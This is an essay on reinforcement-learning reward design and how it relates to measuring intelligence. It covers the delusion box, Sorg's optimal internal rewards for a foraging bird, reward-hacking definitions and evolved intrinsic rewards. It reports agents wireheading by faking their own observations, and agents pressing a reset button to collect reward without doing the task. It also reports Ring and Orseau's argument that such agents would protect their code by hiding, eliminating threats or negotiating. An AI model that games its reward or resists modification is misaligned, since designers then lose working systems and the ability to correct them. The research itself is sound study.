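The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility the more possible environments it rules out, so it looks for observations that it cannot predict. The box is of little use to it because the agent wrote the box's program. It can learn at most that the box exists from the output, which hides the inner environment that it still has to learn about. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best possible knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently, and that only this agent behaves as its designer intended.

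They present these conclusions as "statements" with "arguments" because most lack rigorous proofs. Hibbard's earlier paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also points out that the arguments are not complete proofs. But for the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument needs little more than the inequality above.

### What knowledge-seeking achieves

The favourable result for the knowledge-seeking agent depends on every possible environment being a deterministic program. Later work distinguishes two versions of the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Orseau with an entropy-seeking agent, which looks for observations it considers improbable, and Orseau and colleagues with an information-seeking agent, which looks for observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. The two coincide in deterministic environments.

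They come apart in environments with random events. If the agent can watch an endless series of fair coin tosses, no amount of experience will help it predict the next one. The entropy-seeking agent can go on watching forever. The information-seeking agent loses interest once it is confident that the coin is fair, because further tosses do not help it distinguish one possible environment from another. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) accordingly says that the entropy-seeking agent does not work well in such environments because noise distracts it. If the delusion box could toss coins, an entropy-seeking agent might well use it all the time. (Curiosity rewards in practical systems can have a similar fault.)

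In deterministic computable environments, both versions eventually act as well as possible by their own standard. Unlike reward-seeking agents, they never have to choose between exploring and collecting reward. Their internal score is much more informative than the silent coin player's, because an agent has to interact with the world to rule out many possible environments.

But it measures success at only one goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility functions, whereas designers need a way to avoid self-delusion that works for many kinds of agent. Hibbard's alternative is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. For example, someone who wants their child to be safe would gain nothing by setting a security camera to show old footage, because they would know the footage wasn't evidence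 of the child's safety. Hibbard's page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent then needs an accurate model. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Agents that can die

Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can read and rewrite the agent's code. An agent using the box may not be passive in these environments, because it could lose its constant reward if a rewrite stopped it from using the box this way.

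Ring and Orseau analyse a simplified case in which the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can still see what the inner environment sends, because it only needs to alter the reward. It gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the best such agent behaves the same way as one whose only aim is to preserve its code. They expect something similar to hold for real agents under reasonable circumstances.

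An agent may need considerable skill to preserve its code, since it has to understand its surroundings well enough to anticipate threats. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. But the aim of surviving can also make an agent incurious. Once a survival agent is confident enough that a certain action would delete its code, it never tries that action again, even if the danger has passed.

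### Unintelligent, or intelligent with a poor goal

The case for calling the box user unintelligent rests on the purpose of the measure. Legg and Hutter say that what matters in practice is how well something works, and that an agent with a high Υ must work well in a wide range of environments. A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the box stops doing whatever the reward was meant to encourage, such as washing plates or playing chess, and its observed reward no longer carries any information about the task. Roff makes a related point about utilitarianism, the moral theory she thinks reinforcement learning most resembles. Pleasure in that theory signals a good that exists outside the agent, and on that view an agent that manufactures the signal has not achieved the good. The goal-seeking agent is an even clearer case, because it faked the evidence of reaching its goal, and most people would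 say it never reached the goal.

The other side can reply that a less capable agent would never have found the box. The reinforcement-learning agent worked out that it can control a mechanism its inputs pass through, wrote a suitable program and correctly judged that using it would bring more reward than anything else. Ring and Orseau write that, from its own perspective, it is "just doing its job". If we called it unintelligent, we would have to say that a duller agent, which keeps washing plates because it has not noticed the box, is more intelligent. Ring and Orseau also note that this agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world, so the comparison with drugs is misleading. If its code is at risk, it may have to use those abilities constantly.

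The second argument seems stronger as a claim about ability, and the first as a claim about usefulness. We cannot use Υ to choose between them, because the box is part of the environment and the rewards it shows count like any others. We could count the inner environment's rewards before the box alters them, but this might hardly change an agent's score. Suppose adding a box to an environment takes 10 extra bits to describe. The versions with a box would have about a thousandth of the weight of those without one, so an agent that always uses the box would lose at most about a thousandth of the maximum score. But if Ring and Orseau are right that real agents will usually have something like a box within reach, the same agent could be useless almost everywhere outside the test.

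The environments without a box also help distinguish the box user from the silent coin player. In these environments the reinforcement-learning agent cannot alter its inputs, so it has to earn its reward, and we can see how well it does this. A player whose internal reward is constant does not have to do anything in any environment, so we can never learn from its behaviour what it could have done.

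## A foraging agent given a reward different from its designer's

The silent coin player and the box user both had internal rewards that served their designers badly. But a designer can also give an agent a different reward on purpose, so that it does better by the designer's own standard. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) demonstrates this with a simulated bird that looks for worms. In one experiment, a bird rewarded for eating worms hardly ever found one. When the same bird was instead rewarded mostly for doing things it had not done recently, it ate a worm about every 13 steps.

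### The optimal reward problem

Most work in reinforcement learning uses the designer's objective as the agent's reward. Sorg and colleagues call this "confounding" the designer's goal with the agent's, and call giving the agent a reward of its own "breaking the confound". Using one reward for both keeps design simple, so a designer needs a good reason to use two.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, his doctoral thesis, states the designer's task as a formula:

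R* = arg max_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[U_E(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩]

G(R) is an agent whose design is fixed except for its internal reward R. M⟨G(R)⟩ is that agent acting in the environment M, and h is the resulting history. U_E(h) is the sum or average of the designer's reward, R_E, over that history, and E takes the expected value because chance may affect the history. 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider, and R* is the one that gives the highest expected value of U_E(h). This is the optimal reward function of Singh and colleagues, with a designer in place of natural selection. The formula doesn't include how much R the agent collects, so R affects the result only by changing the agent's behaviour, much like a learning rate.

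If R_E is itself in 𝓡, the agent with R* does at least as well as the agent with R_E. This follows from the definition, which leaves open whether R* ever does better. The formula is written for one environment, but Sorg points out that a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face can treat the possibilities as a single environment that begins with a random draw.

### Six kinds of agent

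Besides its reward, an agent has other settings, such as how far ahead it plans and how fast it learns. Sorg and colleagues write θ for all of these together. A designer with limited computing power can choose θ only from a limited set, and the resulting agent is bounded. Without that limit, θ could specify any rule at all for turning histories into actions. Combining the choice of θ with the choice of reward gives six kinds of agent:

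| | θ that the designer happens to prefer | Best θ within the limits | Best θ without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses R_E | A | B | C |
| Agent uses the best internal reward | D | E | F |

A is the ordinary reinforcement learning agent. E is the best agent that a designer with limited resources can build. In every cell, "best" means best by R_E, even in the bottom row, where the agent pursues something else.

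Each step to the right or down in the table gives the designer more options and takes none away, so performance cannot fall. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. B may be better or worse than D, because tuning the settings might help more or less than tuning the reward.

The gap between B and C is the loss caused by the designer's limits. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E does strictly better than B in many environments, so a well-chosen internal reward would recover part of that gap. Finding the best θ is intractable, so their experiments compare A with an approximation of D. The results show that a better reward can improve a particular agent, but not that it would still help after the designer had tuned everything else.

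### Planning depth

The bird lives in a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows into dead-end corridors, and the bird can change rows only in the left-hand column. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. The bird can move up, down, left or right, or eat. Eating the worm satiates the bird for one step, and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so R_E is 1 when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise.

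In Experiment 1 the bird can see its own position, the worm and whether it is hungry. It learns the probability of each outcome by counting, so if an action has led from one state to another nine times out of ten, the bird gives that outcome a probability of 0.9. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the next d steps, picking at random if several are equally good. The planning depth d limits the bird because a reward can be up to eight steps away. A bird that has just eaten at the end of the top corridor may need all eight: six to reach a worm at the end of the bottom corridor, one to eat it and one to collect the reward. With R_E as its reward and d below 8, the bird sometimes sees no reward within d steps, so every action looks equally good and it wanders.

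Sorg and colleagues wanted a reward that would make the bird explore systematically instead. They considered rewards of the form

R_I = β_E · φ_E + β_c · φ_c

φ_E is 1 when the bird is satiated, as in R_E. φ_c is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. An action it took one step ago earns 0, one from two steps ago earns 0.5 and one from ten steps ago earns 0.9. The weights β_E and β_c say how much each part counts, and weights of 1 and 0 give back R_E. The search only had to cover pairs of weights at a distance of 1 from zero, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the bird's behaviour unchanged. (It would change the bird's internal total, which is the same problem of scale that arose with the coin players.)

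They searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then measured the results over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. At depth 0 the bird does not plan and acts at random, so its reward makes no difference. At depths 8 and 9 it can always see far enough ahead, and no internal reward improved on R_E. Internal reward helped most at the depths in between. At some of them, the bird with the best internal reward did at least as well as a bird that used R_E and planned two steps further ahead.

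### A bird that cannot see the worm

In Experiment 2 the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it sees the worm only when standing on it. It still learns by counting, treating what it observes as the complete state of the world, so it cannot represent having just checked the top corridor and found nothing.

| Agent | Weight on eating (β_E) | Weight on actions not taken recently (β_c) | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
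|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 |

The unbounded agent keeps track of which places could still hold the worm and plans with that knowledge. The bird with the designer's reward averaged fewer than two worms per run of 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird acting at random. Sorg explains that it tends to get stuck trying the same location repeatedly. This could happen if, for example, the bird finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its counts then contain evidence of worms only there, so it stays. But the new worm is always in one of the other two corridors, and it remains there until the bird eats it.

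The recency reward breaks this loop. Each failed attempt makes the same action less rewarding for a while, so the bird moves on. Sorg thinks the weight on recency has to be so large because it must both encourage exploration and outweigh the false predictions of food nearby. The bird's model predicts the worm's location no better than before, but the bird now does about 65% as well as the unbounded agent.

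### Scoring the winner both ways

The winning bird scores 0.0745 per step by R_E. Sorg and colleagues do not report its score by R_I, so the figures that follow are rough calculations from their published set-up, not experimental results. Eating contributes 0.147 × 0.0745, or about 0.011 per step. The recency part can contribute up to 0.989, so the bird's total by R_I is at most about 1.000 per step, and worms account for around a hundredth of that.

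A bird could patrol the corridors and never eat. Going in and out of all three corridors takes 12 steps, and moving down the left-hand column and back up takes another 4. The bird never repeats an action in the same place during this loop, so each action was last taken 16 steps earlier and earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/16), or about 0.927. A longer tour, in which the bird also walks into every wall and tries to eat wherever there is no worm, would take 44 steps and earn about 0.967 per step.

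| Behaviour | Score by R_E, per step | Score by R_I, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bird | 0.0745 | At most 1.000 |
| Patrols in a 16-step loop, never eats | 0 | 0.927 |
| Takes the 44-step tour, never eats | 0 | 0.967 |

A bird that would leave the designer with nothing scores almost as high under R_I as the one the designer chose. Dividing by the best attainable total would not change this, because it would divide every figure in the last column by the same number. The winning bird eats because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. When it is standing on a worm, it has usually not eaten there for some time, so eating earns it the recency reward as well as the 0.147.

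The winner's internal score is still more informative than the silent coin player's. To get a high total, a bird has to learn its way round the grid and keep moving, so the score is some evidence of how well it patrols. But the designer uses R_I to make a forgetful planner find worms, not to make it patrol, and R_E measures how well that works.

R_E has a problem too. The bird that ate almost nothing and the bird that ate a worm every 13 steps have the same senses, learning method and planning method. If intelligence depended only on these, the birds would be equally intelligent, but the second scores more than 8,000 times as high by R_E. Sorg avoids the problem by treating the reward as part of the agent. He uses "agent organism" to mean the decision-maker and its internal machinery, including whatever produces its reward, and says the designer has to build all of it. On this view R_E scores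 the whole organism, and a better reward improves the organism, as a longer planning horizon does.

The universal intelligence measure can accommodate this without change. The environment gives the bird worms as reward, and the bird internally combines that reward with its recency bonus before learning from it. The measure counts only the reward from the environment.

### Other limits and other rewards

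The recency reward suits a bird that cannot see or plan far enough. Experiment 3 gives the bird a different limit, in the Dark Room. The worm is always in the top or bottom right-hand corner, and the quickest way between these corners passes through a dark area covering two locations, which the bird's position sensor cannot tell apart. The bird's movements also go wrong a tenth of the time. With the designer's reward, the bird repeatedly enters the dark area and comes out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes emerge on the other.

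Sorg and colleagues added two terms to the eating reward, one for how badly the bird's model has recently predicted what happens at each point and one for actions the bird has rarely tried. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. The bird is punished heavily for being where its predictions fail, and the small bonus for rarely tried actions gets it to build a model. It learned to take the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, against 0.0138 with the designer's reward. The best agent that avoids the dark area ate 0.0903. Sorg notes that an unbounded agent would probably go through the dark, so the best reward for this bird produces behaviour that would not be best for a more capable one.

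Experiment 4 replaces the dark area with a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. On the fan's square, the bird's intended moves fail 95% of the time. The bird's model assumes that its next position does not depend on where the worm is, which is false on that square. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps trying to push through. Tuning the same three weights raised the bird's score from 0.0335 to 0.0806.

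The experiment also tested whether a reward tuned in one environment works in the other. The reward tuned in the Dark Room scored 0.0782 in the environment with the fan, and the reward tuned with the fan scored 0.0896 in the Dark Room. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave 0.0896 and 0.0801. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two environments are indeed similar. But the result bears on what the reward contains. If the weights worked only in the environment where the search found them, they might simply encode the solution to that environment, whereas a reward that works in both is more like a general way to compensate for the bird's faulty model.

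Experiment 5 uses Acrobot, a standard test that the researchers did not design. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the middle joint, and has to swing its tip above a line. R_E is −1 for every step until it succeeds. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward that follows each action. It stores these estimates by dividing the arm's positions and speeds into bins. The internal reward could also depend on the height h of the tip, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The best reward was about h − 0.1 at every bin size, and it helped at all but the coarsest, which had only two bins per dimension. At many bin sizes, changing the reward could help more than changing the number of bins.

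This reward has the same gap as the patrolling bird's. An arm that could hold its tip just below the line would earn nearly 0.4 on every step without ever completing the task. The reward works because this particular learner, with this arm, swings the tip over the line instead.

### A reward that reverses the designer's preferences

The bird's internal reward still valued worms, but less than the designer did. In his thesis, Sorg describes a case where the best internal reward punishes what the designer values most.

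The agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1. To eat worms, the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat a fish, it must pick up a worm, carry it past some barriers to the fish without eating it on the way, and then go back for another. The agent is a Q-learner that starts out knowing nothing, and it takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward for each lifetime.

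If the agent lives for fewer than 12,000 steps, the best reward function gives it a little for eating worms and nothing for eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best function strongly rewards eating worms and strongly penalizes eating fish, because the agent could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to make up for what it lost while learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best function rewards eating fish and penalizes eating worms, which keeps the agent from being distracted by the bait it is carrying.

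Sorg gave another agent R_E plus the best possible constant, which keeps the designer's order of preference. That agent did worse at every length of life, and it needed a life of about 40,000 steps to switch to fishing.

With a life of 20,000 steps, the agent that serves its designer best avoids fish, although the designer would rather have one fish than 24 worms. By the definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the agent's reward and the designer's are hackable, because they rank "always fish" and "always eat worms" in opposite orders. That is usually a warning sign, but here the designer has used the disagreement to keep a slow learner from starting to learn to fish when it has no time to finish. An intelligence test based only on whether the agent's goals match the designer's would give it a lower score because of the reward that makes it useful.

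### Why the benefit depends on the agent's limits

The bird with a planning depth of 8 gained nothing from an internal reward, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of unbounded agents in general. The paper states the conjecture as E and F performing equally well. But its reason, that unbounded agents can already maximise the designer's reward, only supports the claim that C and F perform equally well. The thesis states the conjecture for the agents that correspond to C and F.

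If θ can be any rule for turning histories into actions, then by definition C already uses the rule that does best by R_E, so changing its reward cannot improve its score by R_E. For universal intelligence, we can treat the weighted collection of environments as the environment M. The unbounded agent is then AIXI, which already has the highest possible score, so no internal reward could raise it. Any real program falls short of AIXI, so a different reward might improve its score.

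The case for a separate reward therefore rests on the agent's limits. Sorg and colleagues conclude that because agents are usually limited, designers should often give them goals that differ from the designers' own, and that the right goals depend on those limits. They expect fewer opportunities to gain from this when designers can choose from a wider range of agents. Sorg finds a similar idea in economics, where Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argue that evolution has compensated for people's limited ability to process information, which is why people still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless.

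The experiments are good evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it does. The researchers built four of the five environments, each to expose a particular limit, and chose reward terms that they expected to help with it. They also found the weights by simulating many birds in the environment where they then tested the winner, so some of its success comes from the search. Sorg says that his thesis ignores the computation needed to find the reward, and that future work should ask whether the same computing power would help more if the agent used it to plan.

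Sorg also ignores the computation needed to produce the reward, which matters more for measuring intelligence. He describes how a reward that penalises every departure from a chosen policy could give any agent a perfect internal score. He presents this as useful, because a designer can use the reward to specify what to do, how to do it or something in between. But he acknowledges that this can move all the computation from the agent into the reward. A bird built that way could eat as many worms as the unbounded agent, so it would be an excellent forager when scored as a whole organism by R_E, but someone studying its planner would find that it did no planning.

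### Automating the search

Sorg partly addressed this problem with an algorithm that adjusts the reward while the agent runs. It estimates which small change in the weights would increase the designer's reward and makes that change. Its computation per step is proportional to the agent's own. He used it to tune an Othello program that plans by simulating sequences of moves. When the program looked 16 moves ahead, the tuned reward beat every alternative that scored only the final position of each simulation. It gave no advantage at 2 moves, and at 32 the best results of the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

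Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use the same two levels. An inner process trains the agent on a learned reward, and an outer process adjusts that reward to improve performance as measured by the designer's reward. The designer can suggest an extra reward as a hint, and the outer process can reduce its weight to zero if the hint is misleading. They also extend Sorg's point from limited planning to flawed learning. A popular family of learning methods follows a slightly wrong estimate of the direction of improvement, and they prove that a suitable reward and discount rate can make the updates equal to the correct ones. Potential shaping leaves the expected updates of these methods unchanged, so it cannot correct the error.

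Designers who want a guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same may still prefer potential shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups Sorg's online method with other two-level methods, and notes that one of them, which learns how much weight to give a shaping reward, has no theorem providing this guarantee. Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024, posted in 2025), lists this kind of invariance among the properties a designed reward should have. It describes rewards from a teacher who knows the best policy, rewards that the teacher keeps adapting to the learner's current policy, and rewards that the agent designs for itself as it learns. The reward that punishes fishing would fail the invariance requirement, because it helps the agent by changing which behaviour is best.

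The same division appears in the training of language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the reward for a correct answer as extrinsic and the reward for correct formatting as intrinsic. Only the reward for correctness is needed to learn the best policy, but the formatting reward can help the model learn.

All these methods need R_E as a number to compare candidates. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, look at what to do without one. It is easy to ask for a racing agent that wins while showing good sportsmanship, but a formula for that may be as hard to write as the reward itself. In their system, a language model writes several reward functions as code, and a filter discards those that disagree with earlier judgements about which driving was better. The system trains an agent on each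 of the rest. A model that can interpret video then compares the agents in pairs, and a person comments on the best one before the next round.

The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. The main experiment used one car on one track, and one of the researchers provided the human comments, so the search was not fully automatic. To save time, the researchers trained the candidates for only a fifth as long as the final agents. The important change for scoring is that R_E is now a sentence, so the score depends on how a model and a person interpret it.

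Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tests whether a reward found by search still works when the environment changes. The agents move through small grid puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. They get a reward for solving the puzzle and another for satisfying four artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and open or close things. Twelve numbers set how much each need matters, how far an event relieves it and how fast it grows back. Metoyer searched for good values for these numbers on two puzzles, and published the plan for the search and the later tests before running them.

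The search worked, but less well than its scores indicated, since the three best candidates from the main search method all scored lower when Metoyer retested them with new random seeds. On a third puzzle not used in the search, the chosen reward did better than the puzzle's reward alone, a standard novelty bonus, and the best reward from an equally large random search. But agents trained with it solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents trained with a hand-designed reward that recognised the puzzle's particular key and door events solved it in all 20. Because the test covered one puzzle and one reward from each search, it is modest evidence that such rewards transfer.

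Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original puzzles with an extra action, a button that set all four needs to zero without penalty. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with no added reward. In an earlier study by Metoyer, agents with a hand-designed reward had also learned to press such a button and stopped solving the task, although solving it was still the best policy under their reward.

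The optimal reward formula allows for this, because it defines R* for a particular environment M, and a puzzle with a reset button is a different M. The two scores can be far apart. The four needs can give at most about 0.64 in total reward per episode, and an agent that presses the button on its first step collects all of it before touching a key.

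## Evolved agents, simulated and living

Metoyer found a reward by search, and it stopped working when the puzzle changed. Animals run a similar risk, because natural selection in effect searched for their rewards too. Sugar tastes good to us because ancestors who liked it left more descendants than those who didn't. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated this kind of selection to see which rewards it would favour, and Singh and colleagues extended the experiments in 2010. The winning rewards encouraged agents to do things that added nothing directly to their fitness, such as opening boxes with no food in them.

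### Selecting rewards by fitness

For each candidate reward function, the researchers put a learning agent into an environment drawn at random from a set. The agent learned from that reward for its whole life, and they recorded its fitness. They repeated this in other environments and averaged the results. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness, which here takes the place of the designer's objective.

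Selection can build into an agent whatever stays the same across environments, and the agent has to learn the rest. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of food that tends to be found in places with certain features. Selection could make those features attractive, but it would not make one particular spot attractive unless animals had fed there for many generations.

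The simulations have no births, deaths or mutations. The researchers tested every reward function on a grid of values, so the results show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether a real population would evolve them. To compare the rewards fairly, they tried several learning rates and several rates of random exploration for each one, and kept the combination that gave the highest fitness. Sorg and colleagues had changed only the worm-hunting bird's reward, so these experiments are better evidence that a separate reward still helps after some tuning.

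### A reward for drinking

The agents in the 2009 paper live in a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divide into four connected rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. Their locations vary between environments but stay fixed for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating satisfies the agent for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink the agent becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

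The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which gives four combinations. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to them. The best was:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 in reward on every step that it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst in this way, and a penalty of 0.04 gave the largest benefit. Larger penalties made the agent thirsty less often, but it spent so much effort avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

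The rewards based on fitness alone came in two versions. One was positive for eating and 0 otherwise, and agents given it did very badly. The other could also include a small penalty for every step without food. The penalty encourages exploration because the agents learn by Q-learning, and their estimates of future reward start close to 0. If each action an agent tries turns out slightly worse than 0, the actions it hasn't tried look better.

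### Playing with empty boxes

The other experiment concerned something more like play than thirst, which is an obvious bodily need. The grid is the same, but two of its four corners contain a box. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

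Singh and colleagues ran this experiment in two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and the boxes always work as described. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000, so no agent can gain fitness in the first half of its life. The researchers compared this half to a childhood in which an animal can play but nothing it does yet counts towards reproduction. They tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the state of the boxes and on hunger, and reported averages over 200 sampled environments.

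| State | Best reward, constant | Fitness-based, constant | Best reward, step | Fitness-based, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
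| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward functions give the most reward for eating, but they also reward opening a box, which by itself adds nothing to fitness. In the constant condition, a hungry agent receives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening one. In the step condition, opening a box reduces the agent's penalty for that time step from 0.05 to 0.01.

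With the best reward in the step condition, the agent spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes and learning the way to them, so it eats at nearly its full rate as soon as food appears. An agent with the fitness-based reward has no reason to prefer boxes until then, and still has to learn that they lead to food. The agent with the best reward also runs back and forth between the boxes, while the fitness-based agent mostly loiters beside one. Running gets more food than waiting because an open box takes 10 steps on average to close and the trip to the other box takes fewer. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents often didn't stop to eat.

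The researchers made this result more likely by choosing a closing probability that made running between the boxes worthwhile, and by letting the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage playing with them. But they didn't design the search to favour play, and it could easily have selected a function that didn't reward play from the 54,000 it covered. The experiment shows that selection can favour a reward for play where play teaches something that is useful later, but it gives little evidence about how common such worlds are.

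The reward for play also has to have a lasting effect. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged, loses its effect as the agent learns. With such a reward, the agent in the step condition could lose the habit of opening boxes before they contained any food.

### Scoring the player at half-time

If we stop the step condition after 10,000 steps and measure intelligence by fitness, the agent that has mastered the boxes scores 0, the same as an agent that never left its starting square.

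The internal score is a worse measure. The figures below are rough calculations from the published rewards, not experimental results. The fitness-based agent loses 0.01 on every hungry step whatever it does, so it has −100 after 10,000 steps. The playing agent loses 0.05 on most steps and saves 0.04 each time it opens a box. Even if it opened one every six steps, about as fast as two boxes could close again, it would have about −433. The agent that has learned nothing about boxes would score higher than the one that can use them, only because its reward function penalizes hunger less.

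Rescaling the totals between the worst and best attainable, as with the coin players, would give the playing agent a good score. It would give the fitness-based agent no score at all for this half of its life, because every behaviour earns it the same total.

Fitness distinguishes the agents once their lives are over, because the player's early practice has led to extra meals. This suggests that a tester who uses this measure has to wait for a whole life, or at least until the learning has had time to improve fitness.

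### Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it comes from a specific rewarding outcome, such as food or a prize, and intrinsic when someone does something for its own sake. The term "intrinsically motivated" goes back to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys that would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Clark Hull's influential theory held that all motives come from bodily needs such as hunger and pain, either directly or because an animal has learned to associate something with relief from a need. On that view, monkeys would like puzzles only if puzzles had once led to something like food.

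Singh and colleagues treat exploration and play as built-in rewards, like food, rather than learned ones. They note that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association between exploring and other rewards. A learned reward also loses its effect unless it is often paired again with the original reward, but the opportunity to explore keeps its effect.

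Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded activity relates to evolutionary success, meaning that an animal's genes last. Eating relates to it more directly than playing with boxes does. Sex relates to it more directly than childhood play, but they write that both "are merely predictors of evolutionary success, not that success itself".

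Barto compares this with learning within a lifetime. A backgammon program can learn to value an early move because such moves tend to lead to winning much later. Similarly, selection can attach a reward to an activity because that activity tended to lead to descendants. Play leads to descendants less directly and less reliably than food does, so its purpose is harder to see. He makes a similar comparison with basic research, which scientists may do with no practical aim, even though practical uses depend on it.

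If Singh and colleagues are right, ignoring an animal's intrinsic rewards and scoring it only on food and sex would narrow the gap between internal reward and fitness but not close it, since no reward an animal feels is fitness itself.

Samuelson and Swinkels, the economists whose account of the fear of snakes Sorg cites, offer an explanation for why selection did not just give people a desire for descendants. They argue that such a desire would work strictly better than any other in someone who fully understood how the world works. People lack that understanding, so valuing intermediate things like eating helps them leave more descendants. Similarly, an agent in the boxes experiment rewarded only for meals could have learned the best behaviour given enough time and a stable world, but it had only 20,000 steps.

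### Animals as carriers of old solutions

The simulated agents lived in the same kind of world in which their rewards were selected, but people mostly don't. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that we should think of organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that evolved because it solved some problem of survival or reproduction. People's behaviour comes from mental mechanisms that selection shaped over a very long time, and selection can't adjust what a particular person does in a particular situation.

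Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who saw people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt increases her number of descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it fitted the body's need for salt and the opportunities to get it in the Pleistocene, which ended nearly 12,000 years ago. Some evolved mechanisms do pursue goals, but probably ones like staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides say that surely none of the mechanisms represents maximizing fitness as a goal, and that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system.

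That last claim seems stronger than necessary. Singh and colleagues easily gave their agents a reward equal to fitness, because fitness in their worlds was just a count of meals. A real animal's fitness depends on grandchildren not yet born, so nothing could supply that reward when the animal has to act. But the argument works even if such a goal is possible, as long as animals don't have it.

An animal's R_I and its fitness can agree well while its environment stays much the same. When the environment changes, the animal keeps pursuing the same rewards.

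### Artificial sweeteners and contraception

Sweetness used to be a reliable sign of energy. A diet drink tastes sweet but has hardly any energy, so by R_I it may be nearly as good as a sugary one. Its effect on fitness depends on the drinker's environment. During a famine, someone who filled up on diet drinks would do worse than someone who ate fruit. Where sugar is cheap and many people eat too much of it, the diet drink probably does no harm and may even help. The drinker's tastes and choice are the same in both environments, and only the fitness score changes.

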